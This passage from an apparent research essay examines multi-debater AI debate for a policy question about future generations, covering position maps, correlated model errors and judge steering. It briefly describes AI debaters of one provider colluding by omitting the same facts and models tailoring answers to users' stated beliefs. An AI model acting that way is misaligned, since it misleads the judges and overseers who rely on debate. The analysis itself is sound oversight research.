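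Some of this gap is to be expected when one model answers the same question dozens of times and dozens of different people each answer it once. The difference was also smaller on a broader measure of variety within each dilemma (0.46 for models and 0.57 for people, on a scale from 0 to 1). But the models did worst on the most evenly divided dilemmas, where a map would be most useful. On these, even a panel of several models misjudged the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable by about 30 percentage points. When Russo and colleagues then gave the models values that people tend to cite on the topic, the verdicts came 64.3% closer to people's and the variety of values rose by 13.1%.

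Some positions may be missing because a model won't argue for them. *POW* (2025) found that most of the models it audited would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, or for views that combine free markets with social liberalism. Others may be missing because the model adjusts its answer to suit the user. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) compared models' answers with claims from real online discussions and found that coverage fell when the user revealed a belief. An official who favours B should therefore not reveal this when she asks for the list. Relying on the model alone would be unwise in any case. The cheapest sensible arrangement is to have several models write a first draft and people add what the models missed.

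### What an argument graph adds

A list of positions doesn't show which arguments depend on which. KITA AI's graphs record this, using the theory from Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments* (1995). The theory is based only on which arguments attack which, not on what they are about. A set of arguments is admissible if no member attacks another and if, whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks it back.

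Take three arguments about position D:

1. Our choices affect who will be born, so nobody alive in 2226 will be worse off than she would otherwise have been, and we owe those people nothing. (The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem.)
2. A choice can wrong people without making them worse off. Whoever buries leaking waste under a future city wrongs the people who live there.
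3. Burying the waste is bad, but it wrongs nobody in particular, so it can't show that we owe anybody anything.

Argument 3 attacks 2, and 2 attacks 1. Nothing attacks 3, so we accept it. That defeats 2, which was the only objection to 1, so we accept 1 too. Suppose the debater for E then adds a fourth argument, that a trustee can have duties to heirs before any of them is born. If this defeats 3, we accept 2 again and reject 1, so D loses its best argument even though nobody has said anything new about 1.

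Unlike a plain list, a graph shows the judge that D's case rests on argument 3, so she should spend her time there. The theory also distinguishes kinds of deadlock. Two arguments that attack each other leave two consistent outcomes, but three that attack one another in a circle leave none, because any argument you accept has an attacker that you can't answer without contradicting yourself.

The drawback is that attacks in the basic theory either succeed or fail, but a judge might think the waste example weakens argument 1 without refuting it. Somebody also has to decide what counts as an attack. And a complete graph would need every argument in advance, which would mean having the debate first. It is more realistic to start with the table of claims and the best-known objection to each position, then let the graph grow. Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, proposes something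 similar for an AI system that reasons about moral problems. The system would start with a sparse "moral map" of who is involved and what is in conflict, and expand it as it questions its own assumptions. Yaacov hasn't built or tested the system, and leaves open how to tell when a map is complete enough.

### Which positions deserve a place

False balance can occur with five positions as easily as with two. Someone could list five views on recent global warming: that humans have caused nearly all of it, about half, a little or none, or that it isn't happening. If each view gets one seat, the view that the evidence supports gets a fifth of the panel, which is even less than the half it would get in a two-sided debate. An illustration in *DebateQA* has this problem, because it sets natural phenomena beside signs left by extraterrestrials as explanations of how crop circles form. Xu and colleagues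 themselves warn that a long list of views may lead readers to think all of them are equally valid.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) counts an answer as reasonable if there is "suggestive, but inconclusive, evidence" for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The second criterion can admit false answers to factual questions, since a popular belief can be false. Used alone on moral questions, it can also exclude views that deserve consideration, as the case against slavery did when few people accepted it. Popularity is still worth knowing. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that a varied answer may include views that the relevant population doesn't hold, so including many views means little until somebody has checked where they came from.

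Others would also exclude positions on moral grounds. The annotators of *DebateQA* removed answers that promoted hateful ideology, and Yaacov proposes a "moral threshold" that would exclude, for example, arguments for discriminating against religious minorities. Few people would want a debater for racial segregation, but Yaacov would also exclude the view that it is wrong to sacrifice one person to save a million, which some philosophers defend. Someone with equally firm views about the future could exclude D, and the department would then have settled part of the question before the debate began.

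A workable rule might be to admit a moral position if its supporters can give a reason for it that doesn't depend on a refuted factual claim, and if it doesn't deny anybody's basic rights. D passes if we assume that people who may never exist don't yet have rights. Its opponents would dispute that assumption, so even this rule isn't neutral. The department should publish the positions it rejected and its reasons. It should also list the level of support beside each position and, for factual claims, the state of the evidence, because telling readers the real extent of scientific agreement beforehand helped a good deal in the experiment by Cook and colleagues.

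### How finely to divide, and who may add

There is no single correct number of positions to list. Russo and colleagues built their list of values from 3,783 different expressions, which a program grouped into 73 clusters. The program chose 73 because that number gave the best score for how well the clusters separated, but the score was 0.09, where 1 means complete separation and 0 means the clusters overlap. Five annotators then reduced the list to 60. A different team could reasonably have ended up with 40 or 80.

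How the positions are listed changes the results. An answer that covers two of four positions scores 0.5. If somebody splits one of the missing positions into three, the same answer scores 2/6, or 0.33. Models may split positions too finely, since *PERSPECTRA* (2026) reports that they overestimate how many distinct viewpoints a discussion contains. They also misread concessions, so they might list a sentence such as "Future people matter, but we can't plan for them" as support for position A.

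Positions are best divided according to what the map is for. C and E would lead to similar policies, so a minister choosing a budget could treat them as one. A court deciding who may sue on behalf of future people would have to separate them, because those people have claims under C but not under E. The department can store the finer version and merge positions when the decision allows it, which is much easier than recovering a deleted distinction.

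Anyone should be able to propose a missing position, at least until the debates start, as participants could in deliberative mapping. A new position should differ from every existing one on at least one claim in the table. E passes this test, but A2 doesn't. An organiser who wanted an extra seat for A could get round the test by adding a claim on which A and A2 differ, so the department should also ask whether the new claim would change any decision it might make. Somebody other than the organiser should have the final say on additions, because an organiser who controls the list has much the same power as one who chooses the motion.

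### No test of the map itself

No published experiment appears to compare the same debate with and without a position map made beforehand. The nearest evidence on accuracy comes from Zhu and colleagues, who started their debates from deliberately varied answers. But their questions had an answer key, and no judge received a map.

*ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) tested a system in which a person discusses a topic with several models while another model maps the arguments. All 12 users said it helped them consider several perspectives. However, the map grew during the discussion and was one of several aids on the screen, and nobody used a version without it. The measurement of coverage is also new. Of the 70 works in Wu and Bodhwani's survey, only four met their criteria for studying whether a model represents the range of views people hold, and none of the four examined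 particular countries or social groups separately.

This would be fairly easy to test directly. Two groups of judges could read the same debate between A and D, with one group seeing the table of five positions first. Half of each group would then vote on "Future people count equally" and half on "We owe future people something", and all the judges would say which answer they now favoured and why. If the table helps, the wording of the motion should have less effect on which answer the judges who saw it favour, and more of them should be able to name a position that neither debater defended. The experiment should also include a table with one absurd position, to find out whether judges take a position's inclusion as a recommendation.

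## Whether more voices protect the judge from steering

A complete list of positions lets the department give each one a debater, and there is an attractive argument that this also makes the judge harder to mislead:

1. Debaters who defend different positions have different interests.
2. When one of them leaves out an inconvenient fact, another gains by supplying it.
3. The more debaters there are, the fewer important facts the judge will miss.

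Suppose the department is considering a flood barrier that would last 200 years, and an unpublished engineering report puts its cost at twice the official estimate. The debaters for A (equal weight), C (no grave harm) and E (holding the country in trust) all favour the barrier, so they would rather not mention the report. D's debater would read it aloud, so adding D protects the judge on this point. Adding a fourth supporter of the barrier would not, because a new debater protects the judge only if they would gain from revealing something that the others would hide.

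### When competition brings out the facts

Economists have studied when competing interests protect a decision-maker from being steered. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, considered parties whose information the decision-maker can verify. They can withhold an engineering report, for example, but they can't forge a better one.

A judge who knows which facts matter and what each party wants may not need competition. If she knows the report exists and A's debater won't produce it, she can assume it contains bad news. A judge who has never heard of the report can't make that inference. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition isn't generally enough to make up for her ignorance, though it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. AI debate is meant for judges who know less than the debaters, so its protection depends much more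 on that opposition than on the number of debaters.

Many claims in a moral debate can't be verified. Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari cite a 2002 result by the economist Marco Battaglini that several advisers can help even then. His model assumes that the advisers know all the facts, the judge knows their biases, and the decision has at least two dimensions. Suppose a finance official wants to spend as little as possible on the barrier but doesn't care where it goes, while a local politician wants it in his district but doesn't care what it costs. The judge can ask the official where to build and the politician how much to spend, since neither has a reason to mislead her on that point. Two advisers are enough here, but only because their biases point in different directions and the judge knows them.

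*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that competition can increase or decrease how much the parties reveal. It identifies a condition under which competing parties reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded, whatever their preferences. Roughly, each party must be able to bring about any more informative outcome by adding to what the others have revealed. A strict word limit might break this condition, because a debater who needs 300 words to explain the engineering report can't do so in 100.

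*Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) has the model closest to a debate with one debater per position. Each party tries to persuade the decision-maker to choose its own proposal. Each discloses more as the number of parties grows, but full disclosure arises only in the limit of infinitely many parties. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye found that two competing senders together revealed more than one did, but not everything.

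These results support the argument when interests conflict. But the models assume that the parties have the relevant information or can choose to produce it. A debater can't reveal a fact it has missed, however much it would gain from doing so, and if all the debaters miss the same facts, their opposed interests won't help.

### How many independent voices a panel contains

The formula that Batra and colleagues used to count three debaters as independent voters also works for larger panels. Suppose there are *n* debaters, their errors all have the same variance, and *r* is the correlation between any two debaters' errors. The variance of their average error is then (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times that of a single debater. With *m* independent debaters it would be 1/*m* times. Setting the two equal gives

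effective number of voices = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Seven debaters with *r* = 0.5 count as 7/4, or 1.75. Seventy would count as 1.97, and no number of debaters could count as more than 1/*r*, which is 2.

Several recent studies have measured *r* or something close to it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two replies. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used rough numerical estimates, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) used forecasts.

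| Study | Panel | Average *r* | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models with 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 of 10 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | 30 answers from different small models | 0.59 | 1.65 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 (from the formula) |

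None of these models had read one another's answers, so their answers were not independent even before any debate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

The majority vote of Kohli's nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. If the models had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent models would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

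Some of those errors may have been reasonable minority readings, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and many questions divided them. But even on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models counted as only 2.67 independent ones. Kohli estimates that ten people would count as between 4.0 and 5.8 on tasks of this kind, so people also err together, though less than the models.

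### Different companies, similar errors

The obvious remedy is to fill the seats with models from different companies, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for it. Across 349 models on a leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Coming from the same company was associated with a further 6.6 points of agreement. But more accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

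In newer studies, whether two models come from the same company makes little difference to how closely they correlate. On Kohli's panel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60, while two OpenAI models correlated at 0.44. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), using an auditor from another model family did not reduce shared errors.

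Choosing members by how they err works better. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel went from being worth 1.9 independent voices to 3.8. This didn't always improve its verdicts. On one set of 400 comparisons, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On 300 comparisons about safety, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time, against 68.0%. Independence is useful only if the members also know something about the question, since members who voted by coin toss would be perfectly independent.

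Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that a few substitutions can improve both a panel's diversity and its accuracy. They started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two. The changes raised one measure of diversity by 25–56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points, mainly by replacing strong models that duplicated one another with weaker ones that made different errors.

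The department would have to select its members using other questions with known answers, and hope that their differences carry over to the debate about future people. Li and colleagues also measured how well a panel of all 32 models reproduced the spread of people's answers, which is more relevant to divisive questions. Depending on the task, the panel did about as well as a random sample of two to four people, so a department that wants to know the range of public opinion would learn more by asking ten members of the public.

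### Counting heads and weighing arguments

The judge can use the effective number of voices to decide how much weight to give agreement. That number is less useful for predicting whether somebody will expose an omission, since one debater is enough to do so.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows the difference. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. Some of those answers were probably lucky, because 15 attempts at a multiple-choice question will often include the right one. Still, a judge who could tell a good legal argument from a bad one would have had a correct answer available to choose on nearly every question.

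More voices can help a judge who weighs arguments but mislead one who counts supporters. They can also help without any argument. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) found that averaging scores from seven models ranked texts reliably on most measures, whereas relying on a single model can build its provider's choices into the results. The averaged absolute scores were reliable for fewer than half the measures.

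### What several AI agents do to a human judge

A human judge may respond to the number of speakers even if the extra ones add no new arguments. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested this with 93 people, who discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The agents argued for the participant's side on one topic and against it on the other. They used the same script in every condition, so five agents presented the same arguments as one.

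People who faced three agents that disagreed with them moved about half a point towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while people who faced one moved slightly away from it. Five opposing agents didn't produce a significantly larger shift than one, perhaps because their unanimity made some people resist. When the agents agreed with people, their views grew stronger with five agents than with three, but neither group differed significantly from those who talked to one.

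The results for social pressure were more consistent. On both topics, people felt more obliged to agree with five agents than with one. One participant compared the agents to "a high school clique that I wasn't a part of". But people didn't find the arguments more convincing when more agents presented them. Among people the agents disagreed with, 32% called the arguments convincing with one agent, 27% with three and 36% with five.

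Extra agents with the same script add no evidence, so any extra influence they have is unwarranted. The experiment suggests that they do have some, but how much is unclear. Each group had only about 30 people, and opinions shifted on video games but not on self-driving cars. People in the five-agent group were also about seven years younger on average, and younger people in that group tended to report more pressure. Finally, the agents always agreed with one another, whereas a debate judge hears them argue.

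In experiments published in the 1980s, the psychologists Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty found that three strong arguments persuaded people more when they came from three speakers than when they came from one, a result called the multiple-source effect. Weak arguments became less persuasive when they came from three speakers, which suggests that each new speaker made listeners think harder. That extra thought would help a debate judge. The advantage of three speakers disappeared when listeners learned that the speakers had worked as a committee, presumably because listeners no longer expected three independent views. The department should therefore tell its judge when one model is playing all the parts, although nobody seems to have tested whether that removes the social pressure Song and colleagues observed.

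### Who the speaker appears to be

AI judges may respond to the label on an argument as well as to its content. The evidence comes from new results on AI debaters by Batra and colleagues, who relabelled another debater's message as the reader's own earlier opinion without changing a word. This multiplied the odds that the reader would choose the answer the message supported by 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. Moving the message elsewhere in the prompt changed the odds by about 3% at most.

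Descriptions of the speaker mattered too. Changing a speaker's stated track record from poor to strong multiplied the odds that a model chose the speaker's answer by 1.7 to 6.7. Calling the speaker a professor instead of a member of the public had almost no effect on two of the models and roughly doubled the odds for the third. An organiser who introduces C's debater as "usually right on questions like this" could therefore steer a model without changing the arguments.

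Batra and colleagues cite research finding that a persuasive participant who is mistaken can also lower a group's accuracy. Each added participant could be one of these, so whoever chooses the participants needs watching as closely as whoever sets the order.

### Checks the department can run

The department can test for most of these influences by changing one feature of the debate and repeating it.

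| Check | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Reverse the speaking order | An advantage from speaking first or last |
| Remove or replace one debater at a time | A verdict that depends on who was invited |
| Show the debaters' answers without their reasons | A judge who follows the number of supporters |
| Give all the arguments for a position to one speaker | A judge who is swayed by extra speakers |
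| Swap the speakers' names and descriptions | A judge who is swayed by reputation |
| Measure how influence is shared | One debater dominating the others |

Other faults need other checks. A different order of speakers won't reveal a biased bracket or a missing position, for example.

Verdicts can change between runs of the same debate, so the department should first repeat the unchanged debate several times. If the verdict changes in two of ten such runs, a single change after reversing the order is weak evidence that the order mattered. Too few runs can also miss a real effect. If an altered debate would change the verdict one time in ten, five runs would show no change 59% of the time.

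For the check without reasons, the department can repeat Shu's comparison with judges in place of debaters, including a group that only reconsiders.

### Measuring who influences whom

When the debaters can change their answers, the department can also measure whether one of them dominates. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, give a debater credit each time another debater moves towards the view it held in the previous round. A model scores how well the debater who moved justified its new view, and better-justified moves count for more. If *p*<sub>*a*</sub> is debater *a*'s share of all the credit and there are *N* debaters, then

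influence asymmetry = 1 − (−Σ *p*<sub>*a*</sub> log *p*<sub>*a*</sub>) / log *N*

The measure is 0 when all the debaters have equal influence and 1 when a single debater has all of it. If one of four debaters has 70% of the influence and the others have 10% each, the measure is 0.32.

Pitre and colleagues use three other measures. Engagement is how far debaters change their views from round to round, again weighted by the quality of their reasons. Responsiveness is how often those changes bring a debater closer to the rest of the group. Balance is low when the disagreement collapses in a single round or swings back and forth. Shu's panel would probably score close to zero on balance, because it converged mostly in the first exchange.

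They report that these measures matched people's preferences between debates better than consensus or an AI judge's score did. On questions with known answers, better scores also went with more correct results, especially when a group that started wrong corrected itself.

A high asymmetry score is a reason to look at the transcript, but it doesn't prove anything went wrong. If D's debater is the only one who has read the engineering report, the others ought to move towards its view. Nor does a high score prove that the dominant debater caused the changes, since the others might have moved anyway. The measure doesn't work when each debater must defend one position throughout, because nobody moves. In that case, the department can ask the judge for her probabilities after each speech and see whether one speaker accounts for most of the changes.

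### What a pass would prove

If the verdict stays the same through all these checks, the department can be fairly confident that it didn't depend on the order, the labels or any one member, but it can't conclude that the verdict is right. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the answer options and made the models' replies more random. Because the panel's members kept making the same mistakes, it still counted as between 2.15 and 2.18 voices each time, and its accuracy hardly changed.

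Checking whether a verdict survives changes in membership and speaking order is least informative when one provider supplies all the debaters and the judge. Replacing one copy of a model with another barely changes the membership, so the verdict would probably survive even if the model had a strong bias. If the provider's training has made all the copies dismissive of position C, C's debater may argue weakly and the judge may undervalue its arguments, whatever the speaking order.

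The company that trained the debaters may also have a stake in the answer, for example when the question is how strictly to regulate AI companies. The debaters then have opposed interests only because their instructions assign them, while the company has a single interest. If that interest shaped what the debaters revealed, the economists' results about competition wouldn't apply. The transcript might show no sign of collusion, since each debater could argue its assigned side and still leave out the same facts as the others.

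The department can make the membership check stricter by adding models whose errors differ on questions with known answers, and by asking people who hold each position to list what its debater left out. Kohli also mentions panels of people and models as a possible way to gain independence, but leaves open whether they would work.

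## What the judge must read, and how the debate stays manageable

Almost every safeguard against steering makes the transcript longer. A complete list of positions needs more debaters, an all-pairs contest needs more debates, and most of the checks repeat a debate with one feature changed. The added length can undermine these safeguards, because a judge who has forgotten the second speaker's argument by the time the sixth finishes is easy to steer.

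### Reading, comparing and remembering

Suppose somebody adds a sixth position to the department's list of A to E. Each speech is 150 words, and each debate has three rounds.

| Format | Speeches | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Two debaters | 6 | 900 |
| Six debaters in one debate | 18 | 2,700 |
| Knockout among six positions | 30 | 4,500 |
| All-pairs contest among six positions | 90 | 13,500 |

At 250 words a minute, the judge can read the two-sided debate in less than four minutes, the six-way debate in 11 and the all-pairs contest in 54. An hour is reasonable for a policy that will last 200 years. But if the department runs the all-pairs contest four times in each speaking order to check whether the verdict is stable, the judge needs more than seven hours.

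As debaters are added, the number of rebuttals the judge must compare grows faster than the number of speeches to read. Two debaters produce two rebuttals a round, while six who all answer one another produce 30. If each speech is limited to 150 words, a debater has 30 words for each of five rebuttals, which is enough to state an objection but not to support it. Giving each rebuttal 150 words would make a round 4,500 words long.

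The organiser can keep the judge's reading constant by fixing the total length, but then each added debater leaves the others less room to give reasons. Under a limit of 600 words, two debaters get 300 each and six get 100 each, or about 33 words a speech over three rounds. This favours positions that can be argued in a sentence. The argument that nobody can owe anything to people who may never exist will lose less than the case for position E, whose debater has to explain what it means to hold a country in trust.

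Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. With two debaters, three consecutive statements contain a claim, the reply and the answer to the reply. With six debaters speaking in turn, the debater who made the claim doesn't answer until six speeches later, so the judge has to remember the claim through 750 words of other people's arguments.

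Two-sided debates can also stay short because Bob only has to attack the weakest point in Alice's case. Irving and colleagues think most long arguments are long because they cover many branches. Six debaters open many branches at once, with 15 pairs of positions that might clash.

### Four teams and one motion

Debating societies have long held debates with more than two competitors. In the British Parliamentary format, used at the World Universities Debating Championship, four teams of two debate one motion. Opening Government and Closing Government support it, and Opening Opposition and Closing Opposition oppose it. The opening teams give the first four speeches, alternating between the sides, and the closing teams give the last four. Each speech lasts seven minutes, and opponents can offer a question or comment of up to 15 seconds.

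Each team competes against all three others, including the one on its own side. A closing team must therefore be more persuasive than the opening team on its side, while adding something new that is consistent with that team's case. Because the four teams argue only two positions, the format tests how judges cope with extra speakers rather than extra answers.

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Debatrix*, tested AI judges on 22 of these debates, taken from the late rounds of major championships. The debates are part of PanelBench, their collection for testing automatic judges. Each judge tried every debate three times and had to name the best team. Sixteen of the debates had two winners, because two teams advance from a quarter-final or semi-final, and naming either counted as correct.

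| Judge | Verdicts completed | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 14% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 35% |
| Debatrix, using GPT-3.5 | 100% | 52% |
| Picking a team at random | 100% | 43% |
| Always naming Opening Opposition | 100% | 73% |

The last two rows are calculated from the list of winners, and they make the results look much less impressive. GPT-4 did worse than chance. It never chose an opening team as the winner, and in 56 of its 66 verdicts it chose Closing Opposition, which speaks last. Liang and colleagues suspect that it favoured the team that could criticise the other teams without facing a reply.

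Debatrix has the model read a debate one speech at a time and write a short analysis of each speech. When the model reads the next speech, it has its earlier analyses but not the earlier speeches. It does this separately for argument, sources, language and how well the teams answer one another, then combines the results. Its 52% means it got about 11 of 22 debates right, compared with nine or ten for random picks.

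A version that reread the full earlier speeches scored only 36% overall because a third of its attempts exceeded the model's text limit. It was right in 55% of the attempts it finished. The notes seem to have helped Debatrix finish debates more than they helped it judge them.

It is hard to say how much worse these judges were with four teams than with two. Liang and colleagues measured the judges' typical error on 100 two-sided online debates, where 0 is perfect and 1 means always naming the wrong side. GPT-4's error was 0.45 to 0.47 and Debatrix's was 0.42, while declaring a tie every time would have given 0.48. On 25 two-sided debates from a Catalan tournament, GPT-4 scored 0.63 to 0.66 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which tossing a coin gives about 0.5. So GPT-4 was somewhat better than chance with two sides and worse than chance with four teams. But the four-team debates were also about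 3.5 times as long as the online ones, so their length may explain the difference as well as the number of teams does.

A later test, *DebateBench* (Tiwari, Seth and colleagues, 2025), also had disappointing results. It gave three models the championship's judging manual and asked them to rank all four teams in 32 debates. OpenAI's o1, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3.5 all had an average error of about 1. If that means one place per team, it is only slightly better than a random order, which would be off by 1.25 places on average. All three models are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

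### Newer models and longer lists

More recent tests don't use debates, but they do show how model judges cope with many candidates. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave models a question and a list of possible answers, exactly one of which was right. When GPT-5.4 had to choose a medical diagnosis, its accuracy fell as the list grew:

| Options | 5 | 160 | 320 | 640 |
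|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.5% | 77.5% | 68.0% | 49.0% |

Smaller models declined much faster. To test whether prompt length was the cause, Lin and colleagues added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text without adding options. On a source-finding task, this made almost no difference to two models and slightly helped the third. On the diagnosis task, it lowered their scores by between 2.5 and 6.5 points on average, far less than adding options did. Prompt length is evidently not the only reason that comparing many options is hard.

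The models also favoured options near the top of the list. With 160 diagnoses in random order, three smaller models took between 46% and 81% of their choices from the first fifth of the list. GPT-4 had favoured the last speakers in the championship debates, so an organiser can't assume that a late position always helps or always hurts.

The figure for five options is the relevant one for a debate among six positions, and it is excellent. The longer lists matter more when the department draws up its position map, because a model that has to sort several hundred public statements may well overlook the ones near the end.

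Finding a flaw is harder than choosing a diagnosis. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested judges on the work of AI research agents, which search for sources and write up what they find. They took records of the agents' work and finished reports, and planted a flaw in a copy of each. A judge succeeded if it gave the sound version a higher score than the flawed one. The best judge succeeded on 47.5% of the reports. Ties counted as failures, so 50% isn't the score for guessing. Accuracy fell further when the judge had to pick the sound version from a group with four to seven flawed ones, and the drop was larger for the long records than for the finished reports.

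GPT-5.4 caught 56.4% of the planted reasoning flaws when it scored individual steps, compared with 22.9% when it scored a whole record. Some of that gain may come from putting the flawed step directly in front of the judge. Reading the whole record was better for noticing that an agent had drifted off topic. A model judging a long debate should probably do both, checking each speech for errors and then reading the full transcript once for relevance.

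The judge should also compare positions directly instead of scoring each one separately. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a test in which a model scored four chatbot replies to each of 5,000 prompts. Choosing the reply with the highest score captured only 21.0% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one, partly because separate scores produced ties in 67% of the comparisons. In a test with two replies, asking the model which was better raised the figure from 21.1% to 61.2%. However, direct comparison takes much more computation, since six positions need 15 comparisons but only six scores.

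### People and long lists

Psychologists have studied whether people also struggle with long lists, a problem they call choice overload. In a 2000 experiment, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper let supermarket shoppers taste jams from a display of either 6 or 24. About 30% of those who stopped at the small display later bought a jar, compared with 3% at the large one.

Later experiments often failed to find the effect. In 2010, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd combined 50 of them in a meta-analysis and found that the average effect of offering more options was close to zero, but varied a lot between experiments. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman found that overload is more likely when the options are hard to compare, the task is difficult and people don't already know what they want.

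All three conditions apply to a judge who has to decide what we owe future people. But six positions would only match the small display in the jam experiment. Most of this research also measures whether people choose anything and how satisfied they are, so it provides little evidence about whether they judge well. The research is a reason for the department to make positions easy to compare, for example by showing the judge the table of claims, but not to limit the debate to two positions.

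### What a third debater does to the game

Adding debaters also changes each debater's incentives. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol defend positions A, B and C, and the judge currently gives them a 40%, 30% and 30% chance of being right. Each debater wants the judge to give them the highest possible probability. Bob and Carol have both noticed a serious flaw in Alice's case, and each has one speech left.

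If Bob or Carol exposed the flaw, Alice would lose 20 points and Bob and Carol would gain 10 each, no matter which of them spoke. Exposing it a second time would have no effect. Either of them could instead use the speech to promote their own position, which would gain them 12 points, six from each rival. The table shows their final shares.

| | Carol exposes the flaw | Carol promotes C |
|---|---|---|
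| **Bob exposes the flaw** | Bob 40, Carol 40 | Bob 34, Carol 52 |
| **Bob promotes B** | Bob 52, Carol 34 | Bob 36, Carol 36 |

Bob is better off promoting B whatever Carol does, and Carol is likewise better off promoting her own position, so the judge never hears about the flaw. This is free-riding, because each would like the other to expose it. If Bob were debating Alice alone, he would keep all 20 points, so he would expose the flaw. With six debaters, Alice's five opponents would share the gain equally, and Bob would keep only four points.

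In practice the points wouldn't divide equally. Judges who gave up on A might mostly move to B, its nearest neighbour on the position map, which would give Bob a good reason to speak up. The problem is that the chance of somebody exposing a flaw depends on which other positions are present.

The opposite problem arises when debaters ally against the leader. Suppose Bob's position, B, leads with 40% and the other two have 30% each. Alice and Carol both attack Bob, who has room to answer only one of them. If he loses ten points for each unanswered attack, he falls to 30% after one round and 20% after two. Their attacks may be no better than the ones he could have made, but together they have 300 words a round and he has 150. Alice and Carol might also keep quiet about each other's mistakes until they have beaten Bob.

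The game is still zero-sum, since the three shares always add up to 100, but with a third player, what helps Alice no longer has to hurt Carol. You can turn any two-player game into a zero-sum game by adding a third player who loses whatever the first two gain in total, so Alice and Carol can have a common interest.

The same difference affects training. Irving and colleagues point out that games with more than two players are harder to solve in theory. A computer can efficiently find the best strategies for a two-player zero-sum game small enough to write out in full. With more players, the problem belongs to a class called PPAD, which has no known efficient general method. Irving and colleagues also note that the most impressive results in training AI by self-play came from two-player zero-sum games such as Go.

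Irving and colleagues do see a possible advantage in adding debaters. Their variant with a fresh pair of debaters at every step can reproduce any two-player debate if all the speakers on the same side share a score. They know of no natural way to do the reverse, so the larger game may be more powerful if people can solve the problems of training and judging it. These debaters still compete in pairs, though, so the suggestion doesn't cover six debaters who defend six rival positions and can choose whom to attack.

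An all-pairs contest adds 10,800 words, but it largely removes these incentives because Carol isn't there when Alice and Bob debate.

### Making the contest shorter

If debaters in an all-pairs contest write their opening speeches before they know their opponent, the judge needs to read each opening only once. That removes 24 of the 30 openings and cuts the total reading from 13,500 words to 9,900. However, debaters can't tailor their openings to a particular rival, and a mistake in an opening affects all five of that debater's debates.

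Grouping similar positions saves more reading. Six positions in three groups of two need three debates between groups and one within the winning group, or 3,600 words in total. But whoever draws the groups has much the same power as whoever words a motion. The organiser also has to choose which member speaks for each group, and that choice can decide the winner. Suppose A and B are grouped against C in the earlier cycle, where A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. If A's debater speaks for the group, C wins. If B's debater speaks, the group wins, and A then beats B to win overall.

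Staged elimination gives the judge even less to read. The judge could read a 100-word statement from each debater, choose two finalists and then read a full debate between them, for 1,500 words in total. Lin and colleagues tested a similar method on lists of answers, in which a model picked one answer from each small group and then chose among the winners. With 160 options, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by roughly 20 points. Shuffling the list several times and combining the choices helped about as much.

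An organiser can steer this format in the first stage by setting the word limit and, if the judge reads in small groups, by choosing who meets whom, as in a knockout. One safeguard is to let each of the four losing debaters write 100 words against the finalists. This raises the total to 1,900 words, and the judge can still learn of a flaw that only C's debater has noticed.

### Fewer replies and fewer messages

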